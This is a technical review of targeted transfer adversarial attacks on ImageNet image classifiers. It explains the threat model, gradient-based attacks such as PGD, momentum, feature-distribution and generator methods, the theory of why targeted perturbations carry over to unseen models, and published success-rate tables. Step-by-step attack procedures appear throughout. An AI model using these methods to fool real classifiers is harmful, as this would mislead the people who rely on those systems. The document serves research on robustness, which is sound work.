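# Adversarial attacks that use the target class's distribution to transfer between models

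## Targeted transfer attacks and what an attacker can know about a class

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier assigns it the wrong class. Most research uses neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as goose, fire truck and snowmobile. An alteration computed on one network often fools another that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can compute the alteration privately on a freely available model and then send the image to someone else's model.

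It is fairly easy to cause some error in the other network, but much harder to cause a chosen one, such as labeling a photograph of a dog "snowmobile". For several years, hardly anyone could do this with only one model to work from. Some of the attacks that made progress changed the image's features, the values a network computes at an intermediate layer, instead of directly targeting the final classification. They moved these features toward those typical of images in the chosen class.

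### The threat model

A transfer attack involves two models. The attacker holds the source model, also called the surrogate or white-box model, and uses it to compute the alteration. The attack is aimed at the unseen model, whose weights and gradients the attacker cannot read. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes a strict version in which the attacker sends no queries to the unseen model while making the image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and distinguishes them from attacks that search for a weakness using the scores or labels the unseen model returns.

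The attacker still knows a good deal about the unseen model's task. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker has training data and a ready-made model for the same task. In the paper's experiments, that data is the ImageNet training set. The two models therefore have a lot in common before the attack begins, because both learned from the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels.

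A network assigns the class f(x) to an image x whose correct class is y. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a nearby image x* with f(x*) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses a target class y* ≠ y, and the attack succeeds only if f(x*) = y*. "Nearby" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation budget ε. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the common choice is ε = 16, so a pixel that starts at 120 must end between 104 and 136.

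### Two measures of success

Suppose an attacker takes 50 photographs of dogs, all of which both models classify correctly, and alters each one to be classified as "snowmobile". The unseen model still labels 27 of them as the right breed. It labels 22 as something else (a different breed, a rug, a teddy bear) and one as a snowmobile. Its error rate is 46%, because it got 23 of the 50 wrong. The targeted success rate is 2%, because only one image received the class the attacker wanted.

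These invented numbers are close to real ones. Inkawhich and colleagues ran two standard targeted attacks at ε = 16 between pairs of ImageNet networks and recorded error rates of 20% to 49%, with targeted success rates of 0.3% to 2.9%. The better attack, transferred from a DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-50 (two common network designs), had an error rate of 45.5% and a targeted success rate of 2.2%. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, the targeted success rate would have been about 0.05%. Real errors are not spread evenly, but the gap suggests that the targeting did transfer slightly.

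Papers report these quantities differently. Some give the accuracy that remains after the attack, which is 100% minus the error rate. "Attack success rate" can mean either quantity, depending on the type of attack, so an 80% success rate means something very different for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one.

### How an output-layer attack works

The standard attacks optimise only the source model's final class scores. A targeted one goes as follows.

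1. Run the current image through the source model. The network produces one raw score per class (a logit), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the loss J, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is minus the logarithm of the probability of that class. The loss falls as the source model grows more confident in the target.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number per pixel value, about 150,000 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each number tells how the loss would respond to a small change there.
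4. Keep only the sign of each number and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip the result, so that each value stays within ε of where it started and within the legal range of 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from the first step.

In one line:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y^*))\big)$$

The untargeted version adds the step instead of subtracting it and uses the loss for the correct class, so that the source model's confidence in that class drops. With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit on the last step. Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300 steps of the same size, which could move a pixel by 480 units, so clipping is needed to keep the change within ε.

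The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size ε, and its iterative form takes repeated steps. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020), the iterative form becomes projected gradient descent (PGD) when it starts from a random point near the image. In practice, people use the name more loosely, and Awad and colleagues apply it to a version that starts from the clean image.

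Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on the source model but weaker on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using untargeted attacks computed on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. One large step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and the related network Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. Ten small steps fooled Inception-v3 100% of the time but Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, so a careful search ends up in a region that only the source model misclassifies.

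Their remedy was momentum. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total g and takes the sign of that:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu \cdot g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y^*)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, y^*) \rVert_1}$$

The division puts gradients from different steps on an equal scale, and μ sets how quickly old ones fade. At μ = 1, the value that transferred best, old gradients don't fade, so g is the sum of all the gradients so far. A direction that appears in one step and reverses in the next cancels out. The error rate on Inception-v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%, and it stayed at 100% on the source model.

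*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem by varying the input image. At each step, with probability one half, the attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. Between the same two networks, at ε = 15, the plain iterative attack had an error rate of 14.8%. Random resizing raised it to 35.5%, momentum to 36.6%, and both together to 63.9%, so the two techniques evidently help in different ways.

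These error rates all come from untargeted attacks. Momentum and input diversity change how the attacker averages gradients, but the objective is still the source model's final score for one class.

### The early failure of targeted transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first systematic test of targeted transfer on ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly and manually chose a target class for each that was far in meaning from the true one. They then ran 100 rounds of optimisation on one network and tested the results on the other four.

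Every image received its target label on the source model, but only 0% to 4% did on the other networks. Untargeted images from the same kind of optimisation caused errors in 61% to 95% of cases, so the perturbations were strong enough to disturb the unseen models but did not push them toward the intended class. The low rates were not due to a small distortion budget. Liu and colleagues' images had a root mean square change of about 23 per pixel value, whereas an attack with ε = 16 can never exceed 16 on that measure. Larger distortions did not help. With only 100 images, a rate of 4% is four pictures, so the differences between pairs of networks mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

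Attacking several networks at once did help. When Liu and colleagues optimised against four networks together, the fifth assigned the target label to between 11% and 46% of the images, at a larger distortion of about 30. This is puzzling because they also found that the gradients of different networks for the same image were almost at right angles, so knowing the best direction for one network is almost no help in finding the best direction for another. Yet the boundaries around the correct class lined up well when plotted on a shared plane. An image can therefore move out of the correct class in many directions and be misclassified by every network, while fewer directions lead into one particular class, which makes a targeted attack much more likely to miss.

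That finding is now out of date. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack called L2T, which transforms the image before each gradient computation, reaches a targeted success rate of 80.5% from a ResNet-50 to a VGG-16 at ε = 16. Another attack, which raises the target class's final score over 300 steps, reaches 22.8% for the same pair. Inkawhich and colleagues reported low targeted rates for standard attacks, but they ran those attacks for only ten steps, which probably made output-layer attacks look weaker than they are.

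### What the attacker can know about the target class

An attacker who wants a model to classify an image as "snowmobile" may know only that the class exists, or may have detailed statistics on how a network represents snowmobile images. The target-class distribution describes how images of the class, or their features, are spread out, which is more information than a single example or label provides.

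| What the attacker knows | What the attacker must possess |
|---|---|
| The label | A source model that has the class among its outputs |
| One image | One picture of the class and access to an inner layer of the source model |
| Many images | A collection of pictures of the class; to train a generator, also ordinary images to perturb and the computing power for training |
| Features in one or several layers | Labelled pictures of the class and of other classes, access to the inner layers, and a fitted model of the features at each layer |
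| A text description | A sentence, and a second network that can compare text with images |

The first row makes the attacker's position look harder than it is. A source model that recognises snowmobiles was trained on photographs of snowmobiles, and its weights hold a compressed record of them. An attacker with only the label and such a model therefore already has indirect access to the class distribution. Comparing label-only attacks with distribution-based ones partly means comparing two ways to extract the same information.

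An attacker can target a class by imitating a single image of it. The Activation Attack, an earlier method that Inkawhich and colleagues use as a baseline, alters a photograph so that its features at one layer move closer to those of a chosen image. The result depends heavily on which image the attacker chooses, and the success rate on ImageNet was low. This is probably because a photograph of a snowmobile, for example, also contains a slope, a rider and particular lighting, and the attack can't separate the features that belong to the class from the rest.

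With many images of the target class, the quirks of individual images start to average out. The attacker can use the images to train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any input image in a single pass, as Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP) does. Or the attacker can model the class's features, as the Feature Distribution Attack does with small classifiers that estimate, from the values at one layer, how likely an image is to belong to the class. The second approach also requires images of other classes, because a classifier trained only on snowmobiles cannot learn what distinguishes them. It needs a separate classifier for every class and layer, so an attacker who wants to choose among 1,000 classes must train 1,000 classifiers for each layer used.

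A text description fits awkwardly at the end of this scale. The attacker may have no images of the class, only the words "a photo of a snowmobile". But the words are useless without a network such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a vast number of captioned images to place images and text in a common space. That network already contains the knowledge of what snowmobiles look like, so the attacker is relying on data that someone else collected.

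### Two questions about cause

When an attack that uses the target class's distribution has a higher success rate, the improvement may come from something other than knowing the distribution, because such attacks tend to change several things at once. They may work at a middle layer instead of the last one, add a term that drives the image away from its original features, or train on many images when the attack they are compared with uses only one. A fair test would hold all of these fixed and vary only what the attacker knows about the class. L2T's 80.5% shows that an attack can be strong without an explicit model of the class distribution.

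The other question is whether transfer shows that separately trained models share a failure. Awad and colleagues infer something similar for networks defended by adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples. When they attacked these networks with images made on other adversarially trained networks, average accuracy fell to 13.2%, compared with 32.9% when both the attacked network and the one used to make the images had ordinary training. They call this "a shared vulnerability". But their attacks were untargeted, and accuracy measures only how often a network is wrong, not which wrong class it chooses. If one network classifies a dog as a rug and another classifies it as a wolf, it is a stretch to say that they have failed in the same way.

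Targeted success is better evidence that two models share a flaw, since the unseen model must predict the exact class the attacker chose on the source model. But it could have more than one explanation. Both networks may rely on the same non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the class in ordinary photographs but that a small perturbation can reverse. In that case they do share a flaw, though perhaps only because they learned from the same photographs. Or the perturbation may in effect draw a faint snowmobile over a dog, and the networks agree because both have correctly learned what a snowmobile looks like.

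## Theoretical reasons for class features to carry over to an unseen model

The case for imitating a class as a whole rests on Bayes' rule. For an image x and a class y,

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(x\mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x)$$

The left side of Bayes' rule, p(y|x), is the probability of the class given the image, which a classifier estimates. On the right, p(x|y) is the density of the class at x. Roughly, it measures how often someone who photographs only snowmobiles would produce an image like this one. p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how common such images are across all classes. The terms on the right describe the images themselves and don't depend on any network.

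To compare a target class t with the original class s, subtract one equation from the other. The p(x) terms cancel:

$$\log \frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(s\mid x)} = \log \frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x\mid s)} + \log \frac{p(t)}{p(s)}$$

ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so the last term is close to zero. If the probability density at an image is 100 times as high for snowmobiles as for dogs, the correct odds are therefore about 100 to 1 in favor of "snowmobile". Two networks that both estimate p(y|x) well at that image must both give "snowmobile" a higher probability than "dog", however different their weights are.

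The image's density under the target class has to be high relative to its density under every other class. ImageNet also contains dogsleds, and an attacker who adds snow and a low vehicle to a picture may raise its density under both classes and have it classified as "dogsled". The attacker therefore has reason to model what distinguishes the target from similar classes, as well as what the target's images have in common.

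The argument makes four assumptions. The unseen model must estimate p(y|x) well at the altered image, but training pushes a network toward correct probabilities only around its training photographs, which don't include dogs with a faint pattern added. Both models must have learned from similar images with the same labels, or the densities will differ between them. The attacker needs a good estimate of the class density, which in practice usually comes from the source model's features and contains that model's errors. The perturbation budget must be large enough to reach a place where the target class is relatively dense.

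### A three-coordinate example

This example is the author's own and uses "images" of only three numbers. A dog image is (−1, 0, 0), and the mean of the snowmobile class is (1, 0, 0). Each model multiplies the three numbers by its weights and adds the results, and a positive score means "snowmobile". The source model has weights (1, 2, 0), and the unseen model has weights (1, 0, 2). Both give the dog a score of −1. The attacker may move the image a straight-line distance of up to 1.5 (an L2 budget, unlike the per-pixel limit ε).

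An ideal classifier for this world would have weights (1, 0, 0), since the classes differ only in the first coordinate.

| Attack | Altered image | Source model | Unseen model | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the source model's gradient | (−0.33, 1.34, 0) | 2.35 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Move toward the class mean | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient attack uses most of its budget on the second coordinate because the source model weights it most heavily. The unseen model gives that coordinate no weight, so the attack fails on that model. The step toward the target class's mean gets a much lower score on the source model than the gradient attack does, but it succeeds on both models.

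Two models with weights this wrong can still be accurate. Suppose both classes spread around their means with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. The ideal classifier is then right 97.7% of the time and each of the other two about 96.8%, so a test on ordinary images would barely reveal the difference. But the gradient attack moves the image 13 standard deviations along the second coordinate, where there are no training images to correct the source model. The step toward the mean ends at a point where the density of snowmobile images is about 55 times that of dog images.

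If the unseen model also has the weights (1, 2, 0), the gradient attack scores 2.35 on both models, so it transfers, and by a wider margin than the class-mean step. It transfers because both models have the same error in how they weight the second coordinate. A high targeted success rate alone therefore can't show whether an attack imitated the class or exploited a shared error.

The last column makes the results even harder to interpret, because the class-mean step also changes the ideal classifier's output. The altered image therefore really does belong with the snowmobiles in this invented world. When the class-mean step transfers, both models are correct, and only a transferred gradient attack shows an error they share.

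### When the image really contains the target

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, prove a theorem close to the Bayes argument. They posit an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what an image shows. Its margin γ is the probability of the target class minus that of the strongest rival. Each unseen model departs from the ideal by some amount D, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If D averages at most κ over the unseen models, the share T of them that output the target class satisfies

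$$T \ge 1 - \frac{2\kappa}{\gamma^2}$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that no class probability can differ between the two classifiers by more than √(D/2). At worst, the target class loses that much and another class gains as much, so the margin shrinks by at most √(2D). Every model with D below γ²/2 therefore still ranks the target first, and Markov's inequality limits the share of models with D at or above this threshold. With κ = 0.05, a margin of 0.8 guarantees success on at least 84% of unseen models, a margin of 0.4 on 37.5%, and a margin of 0.3 gives no guarantee.

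In the experiments behind the theorem, a generative model places a second object, called a "carrier", beside the main subject, and the attack then steers the whole image toward the target class using a ResNet-50. Without a carrier, the attack succeeded on the source model for 93.33% of images, but the target appeared among the top five classes of five unseen networks only 2.17% of the time on average. In one version of the attack, this average rose to 7.23% with a carrier from a different class that looked somewhat like the target, to 15.17% with a carrier meant to share more of the target's visual traits, and to 34.23% with a carrier of the target class itself.

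That order fits the theorem, but a network that lists "elephant" for a picture containing an elephant is working correctly. The theorem also applies only when the margin is positive, so the ideal classifier must already prefer the target. A dog photograph still looks like a dog after each pixel value changes by at most 16, so if the ideal classifier classifies images as people do, the margin is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. The argument extends to small perturbations only if one defines the ideal classifier by whatever patterns predict the class in the dataset, including non-robust features that people don't notice.

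### Fine-tuning the source model to follow the data

An attacker can't readily calculate p(x|y) for photographs, but moving toward a class requires only its gradient, the direction in which the class grows denser. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, borrow this idea from generative models. A method called Langevin dynamics starts from any image and repeatedly takes a small step up the density gradient, with some random noise ε′ added:

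$$x_k = x_{k-1} + \alpha \nabla_x \log p(x_{k-1}\mid y) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\varepsilon'$$

With enough steps, each small enough, the result is a sample from class y. An ordinary targeted attack takes similar steps, but it follows the gradient of the source model's log p(y|x) and adds no noise. In their distribution-relevant attack, Zhu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the source model until its gradient resembles that of the data, then run an ordinary attack on it.

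The quantity they want to reduce is the average squared distance between the two gradients. The data gradient is unknown, but expanding the square and integrating by parts moves everything unknown into a constant. What remains is a loss that depends only on the source model:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

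θ stands for the model's weights, and the averages run over the training images and their correct labels. The first term is large when small changes to the image strongly affect the output. The second adds up the curvature over all pixel values, which would be far too slow to compute exactly, so the method estimates it with one random vector per image. This loss, multiplied by λ = 6, is added to the usual classification loss, and the model is fine-tuned for 20 passes over ImageNet. One pass takes eight hours for a ResNet-50 on a V100 graphics processor, so the attacker needs about 160 hours of training in advance. Unlike a generator, the fine-tuned model can be used for any target class.

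The targeted tests used ten target classes, a budget of 16 and 300 steps. Targeted success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | VGG-19 to ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the original source model | 1.42 | 2.68 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Raising the target's final score | 70.77 | 57.78 | 15.50 | 5.16 |
| TTP, a generator | 81.11 | 83.68 | 46.47 | 28.55 |
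| PGD on the fine-tuned source model | 87.80 | 94.23 | 75.93 | 80.48 |

The first and last rows use the same kind of attack but different source model weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weights better than most comparisons in the field. The advantage over the other methods is largest where the two architectures differ most. Under ordinary PGD, perturbations computed on different source models for the same image were nearly uncorrelated. They became more alike after fine-tuning, as expected if both models now follow the same data.

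It is less clear that following the density caused the improvement. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(y|x) equals the gradient of log p(x|y) minus the gradient of log p(x), so even a perfect classifier's gradient would not match that of the class density. The loss is lower when the model ignores the p(x) term, so training pulls the model away from correct probabilities. This may partly explain why the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 61.06%.

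The first term of the loss also makes the network less sensitive to small changes, and a smoother source model might transfer better whether or not its gradient points toward real snowmobiles. Zhu and colleagues varied the weight λ of the whole loss. In untargeted tests, negative values sharply reduced transfer and positive values improved it up to a point. This shows that the loss affects transfer, but not whether the density or the smoothness is responsible. An experiment with only the first term would help to distinguish the two explanations.

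*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) describes an earlier measure of how closely an attack's direction matches the direction away from the original class's density. Attacks that match more closely tend to transfer better. This correlation is for untargeted attacks, so it is only modest support for the same explanation of targeted ones.

Making the source model more accurate evidently does not improve transfer. Zhu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that another group's method had brought to 80.67% accuracy. Its untargeted attacks fooled VGG-19 42.40% of the time, compared with 53.00% for attacks from the original network. The fine-tuned model had the lowest accuracy of all, but its attacks succeeded 98.26% of the time.

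### A bound based on disagreement between models

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, analyze how much two models can disagree about the altered images instead of using class densities. Suppose that 3% of these images miss the target class on the source model, and that the source and unseen models give different labels to 15%. Then at most 18% miss on the unseen model, because each image that does must either also miss on the source model or get different labels from the two models.

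The attacker can't measure the 15%, since that would require access to the unseen model. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the largest disagreement between any two models in a set H, which contains all classifiers that perform well on the task. With probability 1 − δ over the sample of images,

$$E(h_b, f_t) \le \hat{E}(h_s, f_t) + \sup_{h,h' \in H} \hat{E}(h,h') + \Omega$$

The term on the left is the expected failure rate of the unseen model h_b, where f_t is a function that assigns the target class to every input. The first term on the right is the failure rate of the source model h_s, measured on a sample. The second is the largest disagreement in H on the same sample. Ω accounts for the gap between the sample and the full distribution of altered images. The researchers call it minor and leave it out of the optimisation.

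Ordinary attacks reduce only the first term. To reduce the second too, Zhao and colleagues train a generator against two source networks that start from pretrained weights of the same architecture.

1. The generator alters a batch of images within the budget, and both networks classify the results.
2. With the networks frozen, the generator learns to make both of them output the target class and to bring their outputs closer together.
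3. With the generator frozen, the networks learn to disagree more about the altered images while still classifying the clean photographs correctly.
4. The cycle repeats with a new batch.

M3D trains two networks to disagree while it trains a generator to produce perturbations that work on both despite their disagreement. This should soon eliminate patterns that depend on one network's peculiarities.

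With a perturbation budget of 16, M3D achieved a targeted success rate of 92.41% from ResNet-50 to VGG-19, compared with 78.15% for TTP. From VGG-19 to ResNet-152, M3D achieved 68.41% and TTP 27.18%. An ablation with ResNet-50 as the source measures each part's contribution.

| Source networks used in training | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 trained on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
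| One, fixed | 71.26 | 81.73 | 78.36 | 24.18 |
| Two, trainable, no disagreement term | 76.86 | 85.07 | 79.51 | 31.48 |
| Two, trainable, with disagreement term | 92.41 | 94.39 | 93.85 | 65.36 |

A second network adds a few points. The disagreement term adds another 9 to 16 points on the three ordinary networks, and 34 on the network trained on stylised images, which are photographs repainted with the textures of other pictures.

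None of these versions explicitly models the target-class distribution, and the generator's loss uses only the target's label. Even so, when Zhao and colleagues scaled up the perturbations from the ResNet-50 version and presented them without an underlying photograph, DenseNet-121 assigned 53.73% of them to the target class, compared with 33.96% for TTP. Making a perturbation robust to disagreement seems to have produced patterns that networks classify as the target. This fits the Bayes argument, because well-trained models should agree most where images resemble their training data. As with any label-only attack, however, the source networks had already learned the class from photographs.

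The bound explains less than the success rates suggest. The disagreement between two networks of one architecture can only underestimate the largest disagreement in H, possibly by a great deal. Models that perform well on clean photographs may still differ on altered ones, so H may contain models that disagree about nearly all the altered images. In a likely example from the paper, the perturbations reached the target class on 98.33% of images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 0.85% with an adversarially trained one, so those two models must disagree on at least 97% of the images. If both belong to H, the bound permits almost complete failure, as happened on the second model, so it can't explain why the attack succeeded on the others.

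Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, avoid this worst case by treating source and unseen models as draws from two distributions. Their bound is the sum of the attack's loss on the source models, a penalty for how sharply that loss changes around the altered image, and a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. They explain that standard learning theory doesn't apply directly because it assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, however, differ in design and training method even when they learned from the same photographs. The penalty for the difference between distributions again depends on models the attacker can't inspect, so their attack tries to reduce it indirectly by using a varied set of source models.

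### What the theory predicts

If transfer depends on relative class density, a fuller description of the class should help. An attacker who copies a single picture uses part of the perturbation budget on details that don't belong to the class, and a description based on many pictures includes fewer of them. The benefit should shrink when the description relies on features that only the source model uses, because a better estimate of the class in those features still gives the wrong direction for perturbing an image against an unseen model.

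Transfer should also fall as the two models' training data diverge, because p(x|y) then differs between them. M3D's results offer early evidence of this, as attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 95.57% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained on both natural and stylised images, but 65.36% of the time on one trained only on stylised images. However, models that learn the same mistakes from the same photographs would also show this pattern, so it can't be used to tell whether attacks transfer because they imitate the class or because the models share an error.

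An attack may score high on its source model and still fail to transfer. In the three-coordinate example, the attack with the higher source score fails on the first unseen model. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) explain that such failures occur in real classifiers because an example fitted to one network can fall outside the region that another assigns to the target class. Dong and colleagues gave a similar explanation for untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the two networks' regions should overlap where an image contains strong visual evidence of the target. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the attack that raises the target's final score succeeded on 99.90% of images on its source model, VGG-19, but on only 5.16% on ResNet-152. The attack from the fine-tuned VGG-19 succeeded on 93.82% on the original VGG-19 and 80.48% on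 ResNet-152.

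## Experiments that perturb one image at a time toward a class

The theory predicts that attacks based on a description of the whole target class transfer better than attacks that copy one picture. Between 2019 and 2021, two research groups built attacks that can test this prediction. Like output-layer attacks, they alter each photograph separately in 10 or 20 gradient steps, but they differ mainly in what they move the photograph toward.

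### Copying the features of one image

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, introduced the Activation Attack. The attacker keeps only the part of the source model up to some layer L, written f_L, and runs two photographs through it: the one to alter, x, and one of the target class, x_t. The loss is the straight-line distance between the two sets of features:

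$$J(x) = \lVert f_L(x_t) - f_L(x) \rVert_2$$

The attack takes ten momentum steps to reduce this distance. It doesn't use the source model's final scores, so it can succeed only if the later layers treat the new features as they would treat the target's.

To choose x_t, the researchers kept a small library of images for each class and picked the image whose features were furthest from those of the original photograph. They tested the attack at a budget of about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, perturbations from a DenseNet-121 had a targeted success rate of 75.1% on a ResNet-50, compared with 42.5% for the momentum attack on the output layer.

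On ImageNet, with the same two designs, the targeted success rates were 2.57% and 2.25%. The error rate on the unseen model, however, was 80.6% with the Activation Attack and 47.8% with the output-layer attack. The Activation Attack caused many more errors but rarely made the model predict the chosen class.

Most of these attempts failed on the source model itself, where the Activation Attack reached the target class on only 20.1% of images, compared with 99.99% for the momentum attack, according to the paper's *Supplemental Material* (2019). The researchers attribute this to ImageNet having many more classes and boundaries, so an image can move closer to the target photograph's features and still end up in some other class. Of the images that did reach the target on the source model, 8.6% also reached it on the unseen model, compared with 2.25% for the momentum attack. Feature-level changes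 may transfer better, or these may just have been the easiest images.

Inkawhich and colleagues suggested aiming at a centroid, the average of the features of many target images. Their next attack also used many images, but differently.

### Replacing the image with a classifier for the class

The Feature Distribution Attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues published in 2020, attaches a small network to the source model. This network takes the features at one layer l and estimates the probability that they came from an image of one class c. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each and a single output. The researchers train it on features from the whole ImageNet training set and leave the source model unchanged.

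The word "distribution" is slightly loose here. The classifier estimates p(y|features), which by Bayes' rule depends on how dense the class is at those features relative to the other classes. It doesn't estimate the density itself, so it can assign a probability near 1 to features that no real snowmobile would produce, provided they lie far enough on the snowmobile side of the boundary. The attack therefore still crosses a decision boundary, but one set by a separate small network in the feature space of an intermediate layer of the source model.

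For a perturbation δ and a target class y*, the strongest version of the attack maximises

$$p(y = y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2}$$

The first term pulls the features toward the target class. The second, the feature-disruption term, rewards moving them away from the original features in any direction.

At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the source model up to layer l and then through the small classifier. The loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and 1, minus the weighted disruption term. The attacker lowers this loss with ten momentum steps of 1.6 each, within a budget of 16.

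The weight η is only 0.000001, but the disruption term probably still matters because the momentum method divides each gradient by its size. Once the small classifier is almost certain of the target, the gradient of the first term shrinks toward zero, and the tiny disruption term can decide the direction of the step. The division then gives that step as much weight as any other. If so, the attack first makes the features look like the target and then uses the remaining budget to move further from the original.

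A third version replaces the disruption term with a penalty on the probability of the original class, so it also needs a classifier for that class. The researchers tested all three versions on ten classes to find the best layer in each source model. They then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at that layer and chose a random target for each image. The budget was 16 in all experiments. Rates are in percent, and the two middle columns give the error rate and the targeted success rate for the same attacks.

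| Attack | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19, targeted | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, error | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, targeted | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, output layer | 1.4 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Class term only | 15.5 | 64.3 | 18.1 | 12.6 |
| Class term, minus original class | 21.7 | 91.9 | 23.4 | 15.9 |
| Class term plus feature disruption | 29.0 | 81.7 | 30.9 | 24.3 |

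When attacks transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the class term alone raises targeted success from 2.2% to 18.1%, and adding the disruption term raises it to 30.9%. Suppressing the original class causes the most errors but fewer predictions of the target class, so making a model stop predicting "dog" and making it predict "snowmobile" are partly separate problems. Averages over four random sets of 10,000 images varied by less than one percentage point, so chance can't explain these gaps.

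The source model mattered at least as much as the objective. In the ten-class test, the best attack from DenseNet-121 averaged a targeted success rate of 34%, compared with 18% for the best from ResNet-50 and 2.3% for the best from VGG-19. All three source models and their attached classifiers were trained on the same photographs. A collection of target images apparently helps little when the source model's features represent the class in a way that other networks don't share.

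### Adding layers and the output layer

A classifier at one layer checks the image at only one point on its way through the network. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), extended the attack to several layers and added the source model's own final prediction. With N layers in a set S, the combined objective is

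$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{l \in S} \frac{1}{N} \left[ p(y=y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2} \right] - \gamma H(f(x+\delta), y^*)$$

Here f(x+δ) is the source model's full set of output probabilities, and H is the cross-entropy that an ordinary output-layer attack minimises. The weight γ is 0.0001, again small enough that the term probably dominates only after the middle-layer classifiers assign the image to the target class.

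The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, with a ResNet-50 as the source model. For each pair of models, the researchers attacked 15,000 images toward five random classes each, for a total of 75,000 attacks per entry.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, output layer | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| One layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
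| Five layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 15.1 |
| One layer plus output term | 40.3 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| Five layers plus output term | 57.9 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

Using five layers instead of one adds 19.2 points on DenseNet-121. The objective at each layer stays the same, so this gain comes from describing the class at several depths. The output term corrects a different problem. The small classifier can label an image's features at layer l "snowmobile" with near certainty while the source model's remaining layers still turn them into another class. Adding the output term to the one-layer attack gains 20.9 points. Together, the two changes add 38.5 points, almost the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to solve different problems for this pair of models.

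The gains from extra layers and the output term overlap more in the other direction, from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. Extra layers alone add 24.0 points, the output term alone adds 17.0, and both together add only 29.7. Adding the second and third layers leaves targeted success at about 22%, and adding the fourth raises it to 43.7%. The fourth layer is the closest of them to the output, and it adds only 7.7 points when the output term is already present, compared with 21.5 without it. A classifier late in the network probably has some of the same effect as the output term, by ensuring that the target's features are still present at the end.

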